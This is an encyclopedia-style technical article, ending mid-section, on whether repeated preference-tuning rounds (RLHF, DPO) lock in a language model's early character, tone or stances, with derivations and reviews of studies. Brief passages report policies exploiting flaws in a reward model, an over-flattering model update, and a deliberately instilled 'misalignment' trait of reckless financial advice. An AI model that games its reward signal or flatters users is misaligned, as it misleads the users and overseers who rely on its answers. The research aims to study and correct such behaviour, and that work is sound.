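# Premature convergence of model character under repeated preference tuning

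## Preference rounds, character, and what converging too early would mean

Premature convergence of model character is the possibility that a language model settles on one personality or set of positions early in its tuning, and that later tuning fails to correct this even though better alternatives exist. The concern arises because developers usually tune a model in several rounds. In each round, they collect people's judgements of the model's answers and use them to update the model. People in later rounds therefore judge answers that earlier rounds shaped. If the first round happens to favour a gushing tone, later rounds may correct it or reinforce it.

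A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a model that can continue text in many voices, and later tuning turns that model into an assistant.

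### One prompt through a preference round

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For a prompt such as "I have been offered a job in another city. Should I take it?", someone writes a good reply, and training raises the probability of each token in that reply. After many thousands of examples, the model reliably answers questions, but its answers still vary. If it answered the job question a hundred times, it might ask about the salary in some replies, list advantages and drawbacks in others, and congratulate the user in others.

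In the preference round, the policy produces two answers to the same prompt. One opens with "What an incredible opportunity, congratulations!" and the other with "That depends mostly on what you would be leaving." An annotator, a person paid to compare answers, picks the first. The round stores the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ (for "winner") and the rejected answer $y_l$ (for "loser").

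Annotators disagree with each other and with themselves, so the standard treatment models their choices as probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of preferring one answer depends on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

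The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Adding ten points to every answer's score changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers estimate these scores with a second network, the reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable weights. Training minimises

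$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the stored comparisons. The loss falls as the reward model gives winners higher scores than losers. The policy $\pi_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, then trains against the reward model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

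The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model in the first round. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model rarely gave.

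The reward model can also turn a local preference into a general one. Annotators may have rewarded enthusiasm only in answers about job offers and weddings. If the reward model has learned to favor enthusiasm in general, it will also give high scores to enthusiastic answers about tax forms, even though no annotator judged any.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shorter route, DPO, that needs no separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and this allows the policy's own log-probabilities to stand in for the reward. The loss is

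$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $g(y)$ is an answer's log-probability now minus its log-probability under the reference model. At the start of the round the policy and the reference are the same, so $g$ is zero for both answers and each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. Training then widens the gap between the values of $g$ for the congratulation and the sober reply. With $\beta = 0.1$, predicting the annotator's choice with 88% confidence requires a gap of 20, which is a factor of nearly 500 million in relative probability. Because an answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, raising each one by about 10% is enough to produce this factor in an answer of 200 tokens.

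### What the second round inherits

*SAEExplainer* (2026) used two rounds of preference tuning to train a model to explain features inside neural networks. In the first round, the SFT model generated the answers and served as both the starting policy and the reference model. In the second, the round-one model generated new preference pairs and became the reference model.

In round two, the answers to the job question come from a policy that now tends to congratulate. Quite often both answers in a pair will be effusive, so the annotator can only choose the better of the two and has no chance to prefer a plain reply.

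Moving the reference also changes which policy the KL penalty keeps the model close to. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), a proposal for merging models between DPO rounds, points out that if noisy preferences have biased one round's policy, using that policy as the next reference carries the bias into the next objective. The penalty for reversing a shift can then be much larger than the penalty for making it. Suppose the SFT model congratulates in 20% of its answers and replies plainly in 80%, and round one changes this to 99.9% and 0.1%. Ignoring changes within each kind of answer, the KL divergence of that shift is 1.6 nats. Returning to the original mixture in round two, measured from the new reference, gives a divergence of 5.0 nats, so the penalty is about three times as large at the same $\beta$. A strong enough preference for plain answers will still outweigh it.

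How developers arrange their rounds determines how much of the first round's effect remains. In offline training, all comparisons exist before the policy starts to change, and other models may have written the answers. In online training, the developer collects judgements of the policy's current answers as training goes on. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) reserves the name "iterative RLHF" for a batched version of online training, in which the developer updates the policy, gathers a large batch of comparisons on its answers, and updates it again. Updating after every single comparison would be impractical with a large model.

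Commercial developers have collected preference data in batches for years. Anthropic described such a procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), and Meta described one for its Llama 2 models. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), both companies typically ran a round each week, in which paid workers compared responses from fresh models. Meta also kept 1.5 million older open-source comparisons in the mixture throughout. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports six rounds, each with new preference data. Meta trained the reward model on all the data but used mainly the latest batches for DPO.

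Developers also choose which weights each round starts from. Continued training starts from the previous round's model. Restarted training returns to the same early model each time, so only the data or the reward model carries over. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared both, along with a compromise that starts from a weighted average of old and new weights. They note that Anthropic's 2022 procedure restarted from the SFT model every round. They also warn that with continued training, later rounds may be unable to undo undesirable behaviour from earlier ones.

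However, restarting the policy is certain to remove an early preference only from the weights. The preference can also persist through the reference model, the sampled answers or the stored judgements. The effusive round-one policy may still have written the answers that annotators compare in round two, and a reward model trained on pooled data still reflects the judgements from round one.

### Character and how researchers measure it

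Character training is the part of tuning that developers aim at a model's personality. *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert's chapter in a textbook on RLHF, describes it as work on traits that affect the personality, values or manner of a model's answers. Character here means the traits, values and manner that a model shows across many prompts. A trait is a single tendency, such as effusiveness or caution. A persona is a coherent character that a model can express. Most chat models can play a pirate or a stern examiner on request, and the default assistant is the persona that appears when nobody has asked for another. A stance is the position a model takes on a particular contested question, such as whether cities should ban cars from their centres.

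None of these is visible in a single answer. The most direct way to measure them is to give the model many open-ended prompts, sample repeatedly, and have a second language model, the judge, score each answer for the trait. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini score answers from 1 to 100 for traits such as sycophancy and misanthropy. They counted a trait as amplified only if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than that of the model they had first given the trait. They chose 15 points to exceed the noise between runs, which gives some idea of how small a difference in character this kind of scoring can reliably detect.

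The choice of prompts can mislead, because a model that gushes over personal news may be dry about database errors, and a test made of coding questions would miss the trait. Averages can also hide differences between models. A mean score of 50 could come from a model that is always mildly effusive, or from one that is ecstatic half the time and flat the other half. Results also depend on temperature, the setting that controls how freely the model departs from its likeliest tokens. Anthropic's 2022 paper notes that reinforcement learning tends to reduce the spread of a model's outputs. When its researchers compared models on coding tasks, they therefore tried five temperatures and used the best one for each model. Comparing the variety of models' outputs at a single temperature would partly measure the effect of that setting.

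Judge models can fail too. In one experiment by Roe and colleagues, the trait was a superstitious belief in luck, and the judge gave the final model close to the maximum score even though its answers were mostly repeated lucky emojis. A high score no longer meant that the model had a character in any ordinary sense. The researchers caught this because they also scored coherence and counted emojis. Coherence scores are fallible as well. In the team's DPO runs, they fell only a little while the average sentence length collapsed.

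Questionnaires take less work. A researcher asks the model how far it agrees with statements such as "I am talkative", or with a list of political claims, and adds up the replies. The results are easy to compare between models and with human respondents. But a questionnaire records how a model describes itself, which may not match how it writes. A model that rates itself as reserved may still write effusive answers. The format is also one that users rarely use, and the replies can shift with the wording or the order of the options.

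In *An Introduction to Character Training*, Lambert describes an experiment in which he, Maiya, Bartsch and Hubinger tried to avoid relying on such self-description. They told a model to embody one of two traits without saying which it had picked. A judge model guessed the trait from each of 25,000 answers, and the researchers turned the results into an Elo rating for each of about 150 traits. (Elo ratings come from chess and use the same kind of formula as Bradley-Terry.) This measures the model's choice without asking for its opinion. The ratings are relative, though, so a trait can drop in the ranking merely because others rose, and every comparison is subject to the judge's errors.

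Ordinary product testing does not fill the gap. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. Lambert recounts that neither offline evaluations nor trials on live users had detected the problem.

### Where the term comes from

"Premature convergence" is a term from evolutionary computation, which searches for good designs by imitating natural selection. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one's fitness, and breeds the next generation by recombining and mutating the better ones. In the 1970s, De Jong studied how well such populations search landscapes with many separate peaks in *An Analysis of the Behavior of a Class of Genetic Adaptive Systems*. In *Maintaining Diversity in Genetic Search*, Mauldin (1984) described premature convergence as already known to plague these algorithms and defined it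 as convergence of the population to a sub-optimal point. Forcing the population to stay diverse improved the best solution he found but worsened the average one.

Hornby (2006), in *ALPS*, gives the definition that carries over best. A population has converged prematurely when its genetic material is so uniform that mutation and recombination can no longer produce anything that leads to a better region, so running the program longer doesn't help. Hornby adds that methods for preserving diversity can only find solutions within reach of the initial population, and that going beyond those requires new, randomly generated candidates.

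Losing variety is different from reaching a bad outcome, because a population that has become uniform may have found the best possible solution. *Evolutionary Landscape and Management of Population Diversity* (2015) uses "gene convergence" for the loss of diversity and reserves "premature convergence" for settling on a poor solution.

In preference tuning there is usually just one model, so the population corresponds to the range of answers the policy is reasonably likely to give. The fitness score corresponds to the annotator's choice or the reward model's output, and the lost alternatives are answers that have become too rare to be judged. Wolf and colleagues collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions per round, with two answers to each. If a policy gives a plain reply one time in a hundred, a round will contain about twenty plain replies. At one time in 100,000, the chance of even one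 is about 2%, so annotators who all preferred plain replies would probably have no chance to choose one.

The analogy is imperfect in two ways. Once a gene vanishes from a population, only mutation can recreate it, whereas a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, and a developer can write plain answers and train on them. Evolutionary programs also typically optimize a fixed fitness function, while annotators' tastes, instructions and prompts change between rounds. Both differences make it easier for a language model than for a population to recover from premature convergence, provided that someone notices the problem.

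### Narrowing, persistence and lock-in

Imagine that the assistant with the job question came out of round one effusive. Three different complaints are possible.

A researcher samples a hundred answers to the question and finds that 95 open with nearly the same congratulation, whereas the SFT model's answers varied widely. This is narrowing, a drop in the variety of answers to the same prompt.

Round two trains arithmetic. Annotators choose the answer with the correct sum and ignore the tone, so the assistant gets better at sums but stays as effusive as before. This is an example of persistence, where a trait remains after training that did not aim to remove it. It is hardly surprising here, since nothing in the round discouraged the effusive tone.

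In round three the developer decides to remove the effusiveness and instructs annotators to prefer plain answers. The round has about as many comparisons as round one, a similar $\beta$ and a similar number of training steps. If the assistant is still effusive afterwards, that is lock-in: an early trait survived later training of ordinary strength that was meant to remove it. The training has to be of ordinary strength because enough training can overwrite almost anything in a network, and surviving a single weak attempt is little evidence of lock-in.

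Evidence that a trait is strong, that a model's answers have narrowed, or that a trait persists across rounds is weak evidence for the other two. An assistant can be consistently effusive and still word its answers in many different ways. Roe and colleagues saw something like this when they repeated DPO: as a trait grew stronger, the spread of the model's next-token choices at first increased. A policy might also narrow to gushing answers in round one and then to curt ones in round two, so that it narrows in both rounds but neither trait persists.

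Premature convergence is a larger claim than any of the three because it includes a value judgement. The character must be worse than some alternative that the early rounds never properly tried, and later rounds must fail to correct this. Much of the stability that developers work for is therefore not premature convergence. Lambert describes the aim of character training as a "stable, base persona". An assistant that stays honest through six rounds of coding practice has kept a trait its developer wanted, but it would be a fault if the trait that persisted were flattery. Measuring stability alone can't distinguish these cases.

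### A test for lock-in

A cleaner way to test whether early preference rounds set a model's character is to train several models differently in those rounds, give them all the same later training, and check whether they end up with the same character. Following one model over several rounds can't show this, because nobody knows how it would have turned out with different early training.

Take one SFT model and make two copies. Copy A goes through a first round in which annotators prefer effusive answers, copy B through one in which they prefer plain answers. Both then continue through identical later rounds that favour plain answers, with the same prompts, judges, $\beta$ and number of steps. If $s_A(k)$ and $s_B(k)$ are their effusiveness scores after $k$ of these shared rounds, the share of the early difference that survives is

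$$R_k = \frac{s_A(k) - s_B(k)}{s_A(0) - s_B(0)}$$

Suppose the copies score 80 and 30 after their separate first rounds. If the shared rounds bring them to 34 and 31, then $R_k$ is 0.06, the remaining gap is within the noise of a judge model, and the early round had no detectable lasting effect on the trait. If they end at 75 and 31, $R_k$ is 0.88 and the early round largely decided the outcome. The experiment needs several repetitions with different random seeds, since two identical copies would also drift apart somewhat. If the shared rounds ignored tone, the experiment would only test whether the early difference persists without further training on tone.

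"The same later training" is hard to arrange if each copy generates its own answers for the annotators. The two copies then train on different data even under identical rules, and copy A may never produce a plain answer for the annotators to choose. So it helps to run the test twice, once with each copy's own answers and once with a fixed set of comparisons that both copies share. If the copies become alike only when trained on the shared set, the problem is sampling, and a developer can fix it by supplying plain answers from elsewhere. If they stay different in both tests, the difference in their weights is harder to train away.

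Wolf and colleagues come close to this design by comparing continued training, in which a policy's weights carry its early history, with restarted training, in which they do not. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human annotators over four rounds. Some continued policies learned early on to exploit flaws in the smaller reward model they trained against, and they did not recover in later rounds. Restarted policies that used the same method of combining data improved each time. But the policies had only 410 million parameters, each generated its own comparisons, and the researchers measured the quality of answers, so it is unclear whether a tone or a stance would be as hard to change.

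## What the mathematics of repeated rounds predicts

The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how much of an early stance would survive if every preference round reached that solution. Real rounds stop well short of it, but the calculation still separates the persistence caused by the objective from the persistence caused by small samples and unfinished training.

### The optimum of one round

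For a single prompt, the objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both terms are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

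The denominator on the right does not sum to one over all answers. Dividing it by its sum, $Z$, turns it into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The policy has no influence on $Z$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when the policy equals $\pi^*$. Comparing two answers $a$ and $b$ makes $Z$ cancel:

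$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

The reference model sets the starting odds, and the reward multiplies them. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) derives most of its results from this ratio. The ratio also applies when $a$ and $b$ are stances rather than single answers, if all the answers that take a given stance earn the same reward, because their probabilities can then be added together.

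### Fixed and moving references

Let $\pi_0$ be the SFT model and $r_t$ the reward in round $t$, with the same $\beta$ throughout. If every round penalises departures from $\pi_0$, the solution of round $t$ is

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\beta}$$

The previous policy $\pi_{t-1}$ does not appear in this formula, so ten rounds with the same reward produce the same policy as one round. A later round with a different reward removes all effect of the earlier one, unless the later round's reward model also trains on the old comparisons.

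With a moving reference, as in iterative DPO, $\pi_{t-1}$ takes the place of $\pi_0$. Substituting one round's solution into the next gives

$$\pi_t(y) \propto \pi_{t-1}(y)\,e^{r_t(y)/\beta} \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r_1(y) + r_2(y) + \dots + r_t(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The rewards now add up across rounds. If the reward is the same in each round, $t$ rounds have the same effect as a single round with $\beta$ divided by $t$.

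With a moving reference, the policy retains the effects of every round, but these effects are summed, so the first round counts exactly as much as the sixth. Three rounds that favour effusive answers by one point, followed by three that favour plain answers by one point, restore the SFT model's original proportions. A single corrective round after the three effusive ones would not. An early round can count for more than a late one only if it affects the samples, judgements or updates of later rounds.

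*TPMM-DPO* traces a bias to noisy preferences. This bias accumulates in the same sum if the errors are consistent. For example, if annotators always favour longer answers, that error grows as fast as any real preference. Errors that are independent from round to round partly cancel, so after nine rounds the typical random error has grown threefold, while the real preference has grown ninefold.

### A stance that starts at 10%

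Suppose an SFT model supports banning cars from city centres in 10% of its answers and opposes it in the other 90%. When judges compare a supporting answer with an opposing one, they prefer the supporting answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score difference of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405. The odds of support start at 1 to 9, and each round therefore multiplies them by $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

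| Rounds completed | $\beta = 1$, fixed reference | $\beta = 1$, moving reference | $\beta = 0.1$, fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 14% | 87% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 87% |
| 5 | 14% | 46% | 87% |
| 6 | 14% | 56% | 87% |
| 10 | 14% | 87% | 87% |

With $\beta = 1$ and a fixed reference, the model keeps opposing car bans in 86% of its answers however many rounds the developer runs, although most judges disagree with that stance. With a moving reference, support becomes the majority stance in round six. At $\beta = 0.1$, one round is enough to make support the majority stance, and a second round with a moving reference would raise support to 99.7% of answers.

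The low setting is closer to practice. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts typical values between 0.01 and 0.1 for both RLHF and DPO. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a rarer but better answer becomes as likely as a common one when the setting equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability under the reference model. For the car ban, that value is $0.405/\log 9$, or 0.18. They tested the rule on a small simulated problem with two good answers, where the better one was rarer. The rule predicted a switch at 0.132, and the trained policy switched its preference between 0.15 and 0.10.

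Rarer stances need a lower $\beta$ or more rounds. If the SFT model supported car bans in only one answer in a thousand, a fixed reference with $\beta = 0.1$ would hold support at about 5% indefinitely, while a moving reference would bring it to 77% in the second round. A fixed reference can thus preserve a stance that judges dislike, but it preserves the SFT model's stance, regardless of how the early preference rounds changed it.

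In all these cases, the optimal policy can move away from any stance, provided the alternative starts with some probability. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the corollary that if the reference model gives every answer a non-zero probability, so does the optimal policy. The paper concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, meaning the concentration of a policy on one or a few kinds of answer. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude from the same formula that KL-penalised training is designed to produce mode collapse. The two papers mean different things by collapse. The corollary rules out probabilities of exactly zero, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues ask whether all the good answers remain likely. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 between two equally familiar answers makes the better one more than $10^{43}$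 times as likely. A later round with the opposite reward would in theory restore the other answer, but in practice that answer would never appear in a sample.

### Theorems about narrowing

Slocum and colleagues show that if a share $p$ of raters prefers answer $y$ to the alternative, the optimal policy gives $y$ a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.1$, this raises the vote shares to the tenth power, so if the reference model gives both answers equally often, an answer that 80% of raters prefer makes up 99.9999% of the policy's answers. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reward model fits them perfectly, and that training reaches the optimum. They extend the result to more than two answers under a similar assumption.

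This is a strong result about narrowing, but it counts against lock-in, because the exponent that turns a small majority into a large one also makes the policy quick to change sides. With an evenly divided fixed reference and $\beta = 0.1$, a 55% majority yields a policy that takes the majority's side 88% of the time. If support for that side then falls to 45%, the next round's optimal policy takes it only 12% of the time. Slocum and colleagues also concede that some overweighting of the majority can help. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of the datasets they trained on, and where the disagreement is just error, concentrating on the majority answer works like taking a vote.

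When two answers earn the same reward, the exponential factor is one, and the answers keep the ratio they had under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this holds at every value of $\beta$, so weakening the penalty does not make the rarer answer more likely relative to the other. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same result for DPO, applied to programs that fix software and pass or fail a set of tests.

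This predicts that character will persist. If tone is unrelated to accuracy, rewarding only correct sums leaves the ratio of effusive to plain answers unchanged, even after a hundred rounds and with either kind of reference. Even a link between tone and accuracy would change the ratio little. Suppose the SFT model's plain answers are correct 90% of the time and its effusive ones 80%. Training on correctness removes the wrong answers of both kinds, which raises the odds of a plain answer by a factor of at most 9/8, however many rounds follow. The tone is not locked in, because a small reward for plainness would still change it.

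In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) instead want the policy to reproduce the proportions in which people prefer the answers. They show that KL-penalised training misses this target even with a perfect reward model. At $\beta = 1$, it succeeds only if the reference model gives the answers equal probability. In the car-ban example, judges favour support 60% of the time, but the policy gives that answer 14% of the time. Replacing the KL penalty with another standard measure of divergence does not remove the bias.

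When the policy completely ignores a minority preference, they call it preference collapse. Taken literally, this would be lock-in, because a probability of zero stays zero whatever reward multiplies it. But their equation produces it only when the reference model gives one answer a relative probability of exactly 0 or 1, which a language model never does. They also describe a 99-to-1 reference as extreme enough for collapse, but with the 60% judges the rare answer would still rise from 1% to 1.5%, and a lower $\beta$ would raise it further.

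Their evidence that near-total imbalance is common comes from two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They sampled two answers to each prompt and found that one was usually far more probable than the other. They suspect length is responsible, since each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. The imbalance is between particular wordings, but a stance can be expressed in thousands of them, and their probabilities add up. A model may therefore be evenly divided between two stances even if one answer in almost every pair is far more probable than the other.

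Dropping the KL penalty would not restore variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the concentration to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study of planning, likewise finds that variety declines continuously without the penalty. With it, the policy keeps some variety, but a poor starting model can hold learning back. A developer who wants to move a model away from the SFT model's stance faces the same trade-off.

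### Retraining on chosen outputs

These theorems concern a single optimum. Other work follows the policy from round to round under a simpler kind of training, in which the model produces $K$ candidates, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) is motivated by image generators, where users choose one of four pictures and the chosen pictures end up in later training data.

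When $K$ is very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by $e^{r}$ and rescales. This is the moving-reference formula with $\beta = 1$, so $t$ rounds of imitation match one round of RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$. The match is surprising because the training data contains no rewards or rejected outputs.

Stances spread more slowly when each round has few candidates. Ferbach and colleagues show that one round can multiply an output's probability by at most $K$, the number of candidates. When each choice is between two answers, a stance with probability $q$ that wins 60% of its contests has probability $q(1.2 - 0.2q)$ after one round. Starting from 10%, support for the car ban passes one half in round twelve instead of round six.

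The process provably ends with all the probability on the highest-reward outputs that the initial model could produce, in their original proportions. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model able to represent any distribution, a fixed reward, and an initial model that gives the best outputs some probability. This outcome is the most complete form of narrowing, but the stance that survives is the one judges rate highest, even if it was rare at first. A stance that was common at first disappears if judges rate it lower.

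*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) analyzes a training loop in which judges can differ in taste and choose inconsistently, and the developer can mix a fixed share $\alpha$ of reference data into every round. Without reference data, the loop still converges, but a small change in the rewards can drastically alter its endpoint. For example, if judges prefer support for car bans 50.5% of the time, support eventually takes over, but at 49.5% it vanishes.

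When $\alpha$ is greater than $(K-1)/K$, the loop converges to the same endpoint from any starting model. If the two-copy test for lock-in uses two candidates per choice and 60% reference data in the shared rounds, the statistical distance between the copies shrinks by at least 20% a round, so at most 11% of it remains after ten rounds.

That guarantee requires over half the training data to come from the reference model with two candidates, and over seven-eighths with eight. It also keeps the policy close to the reference. If the SFT model supplies the 60% in the car-ban example, support settles at about 11%, although the judges still prefer it. The early rounds have no lasting effect because no round can change the policy much. Whether the loop converges at lower values of $\alpha$ is an open question. Zhao and colleagues also describe their update as similar but not identical to DPO.

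### What can block escape in practice

Suppose instead that judges in the car-ban example prefer opposition 60% of the time in round one, with $\beta = 0.1$. Support falls from 10% of answers to 0.19%. The developer then changes the instructions so that judges in round two prefer support 60% of the time. With a moving reference, the ideal solution returns support to exactly 10%, and with a fixed reference it raises support to 87%. Both results assume that the policy learns in round two how judges rate supporting answers, but it now hardly ever writes one.

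If the rare stance has a probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one of eight sampled answers takes it is $1 - 0.999^8$, or 0.8%. In a round of 10,000 prompts, about 80 would show it. After two hostile rounds, the stance's probability would be 0.003%, and only two or three prompts would show it. At probabilities this low, the order of the rounds begins to matter, because an early round can remove the evidence that a later round would need to reverse its effect.

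Eighty examples may still be enough. The policy's answers to different prompts come from the same weights, so training on one prompt can change its answers to others. A rare stance is also probably more common on some prompts than on others. An average of 0.1% could come from a handful of prompts on which the stance is common, and those prompts would regularly produce comparisons that include it.

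The effect of a rare sample depends on the algorithm. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. In its usual form, each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If one of eight answers earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is 2.6 and theirs are −0.4, so GRPO strongly reinforces a rare success when it is sampled.

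If all eight answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no signal about which is better. This happens often with pass-or-fail rewards. A reward model with finely graded scores rarely produces exact ties, but it can only rank the answers the policy has written, just as an annotator given two effusive answers can only choose between them.

Researchers disagree about why such training settles on one kind of answer. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the direction in which methods like GRPO measure KL divergence makes them reinforce the first high-reward solution they find and stop exploring. GX-Chen and colleagues argue, in effect, that direction matters little for a model flexible enough to represent several good answers, because the target distribution is already concentrated. The disagreement matters for lock-in because, if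 Li and colleagues are right, the policy may keep whichever good answer it found first. If the target is responsible, the final answer depends on the rewards and the reference model, so two runs that share them should end up alike.

DPO has a different weakness, which comes from how it pushes rejected answers down. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland (2025) with naming it the squeezing effect. A model calculates next-token probabilities from raw scores, one for each possible token. A training step that makes one token less likely lowers that token's score and raises the others, each in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most.

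Suppose that at some point in a rejected answer, the model would continue effusively with probability 90%, plainly with 9.9% and rudely with 0.1%. If the rejected text is the rude continuation, one large training step against it (a step size of 1) raises the probability of the effusive continuation to 95.3% and lowers that of the plain one to 4.7%. The rude continuation had almost no probability to lose, so the effusive one gained mostly at the expense of the plain one, which no judge had rejected. If the rejected text had been effusive, the same step would have raised the plain continuation to 11.8%. Training also pushes up the probability of the preferred answer, but this doesn't reliably compensate, because once the wording of the two answers diverges, the two pushes apply in different contexts.

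*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that squeezing is stronger when the rejected answer was already improbable. Squeezing can even make the preferred answer less likely. *MaPPO* (2025) cites several analyses in which DPO lowers the probability of both the preferred and rejected answers while raising that of the answer the model is most confident in. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reproduces this shift in ordinary multi-class logistic regression, so it is not limited to language models, but stresses that lowering the probability of rejected answers is usually harmless.

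Ren and Sutherland analyze the steps of training, whereas the theorems about narrowing describe its endpoint. DPO and RLHF share the same optimum, so squeezing would not matter if training ran to completion on enough comparisons. Otherwise, squeezing implies narrowing, and it can contribute to lock-in if the most likely answer is the one the developer wants to remove. It also complicates the obvious remedy for poor sampling, which is to add comparisons written elsewhere. If an effusive policy trains on plain answers paired with rude ones, both kinds are improbable under the policy, and training may shift some probability to effusive answers that appear in none of the comparisons. Pairing plain answers with the policy's own effusive ones avoids this.

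Finally, judges may come to favour what the current model already does. Human annotators can get used to the model's style, and a judge model trained on earlier answers may score similar answers higher. Ferbach et al. and Zhao et al. both keep the reward function fixed, so their theorems don't cover this effect.

Suppose that in the car-ban example judges would prefer support 60% of the time on its merits, but familiarity adds up to 0.8 points to the score of whichever stance is more common, in proportion to its lead. When support stands at 10%, opposition leads by 80 percentage points and gains 0.64 points, which outweighs support's 0.405-point advantage on its merits. Judges then choose support only 44% of the time, and with a moving reference, support shrinks further each round. If support had started above about 25%, it would have grown until it took over. Two copies of the model starting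 on opposite sides of that threshold would therefore move apart under identical rules, and the judges in each case would appear to approve of the result.

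## Experiments that run several preference rounds in a row

Two studies come closest to testing whether early preference rounds permanently set a model's character, but neither tests it fully. Roe and colleagues followed traits such as misanthropy through repeated rounds of DPO without trying to reverse them. Wolf and colleagues checked whether policies that went wrong in an early round of RLHF recovered in later ones, but they measured answer quality, which is a poor indicator of tone or stance.

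### Copying a trait without preferences

Roe and colleagues first tried a loop without preference judgements. They fine-tuned a model on a small set of examples of a trait and had it answer open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate those answers, used that copy's answers to train the next fresh copy, and so on. Because every copy started from the original weights, a trait could pass from one copy to the next only through the answers.

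The seven traits tested were bliss (a mystical, effusive manner), superstition about luck, sycophancy, hopelessness, misanthropy, pessimism about NVIDIA's share price, and misalignment (in the form of reckless financial advice). Most of the examples were extreme. In one, a user complains of feeling invisible, and the bliss persona replies that "the Spiral sees all".

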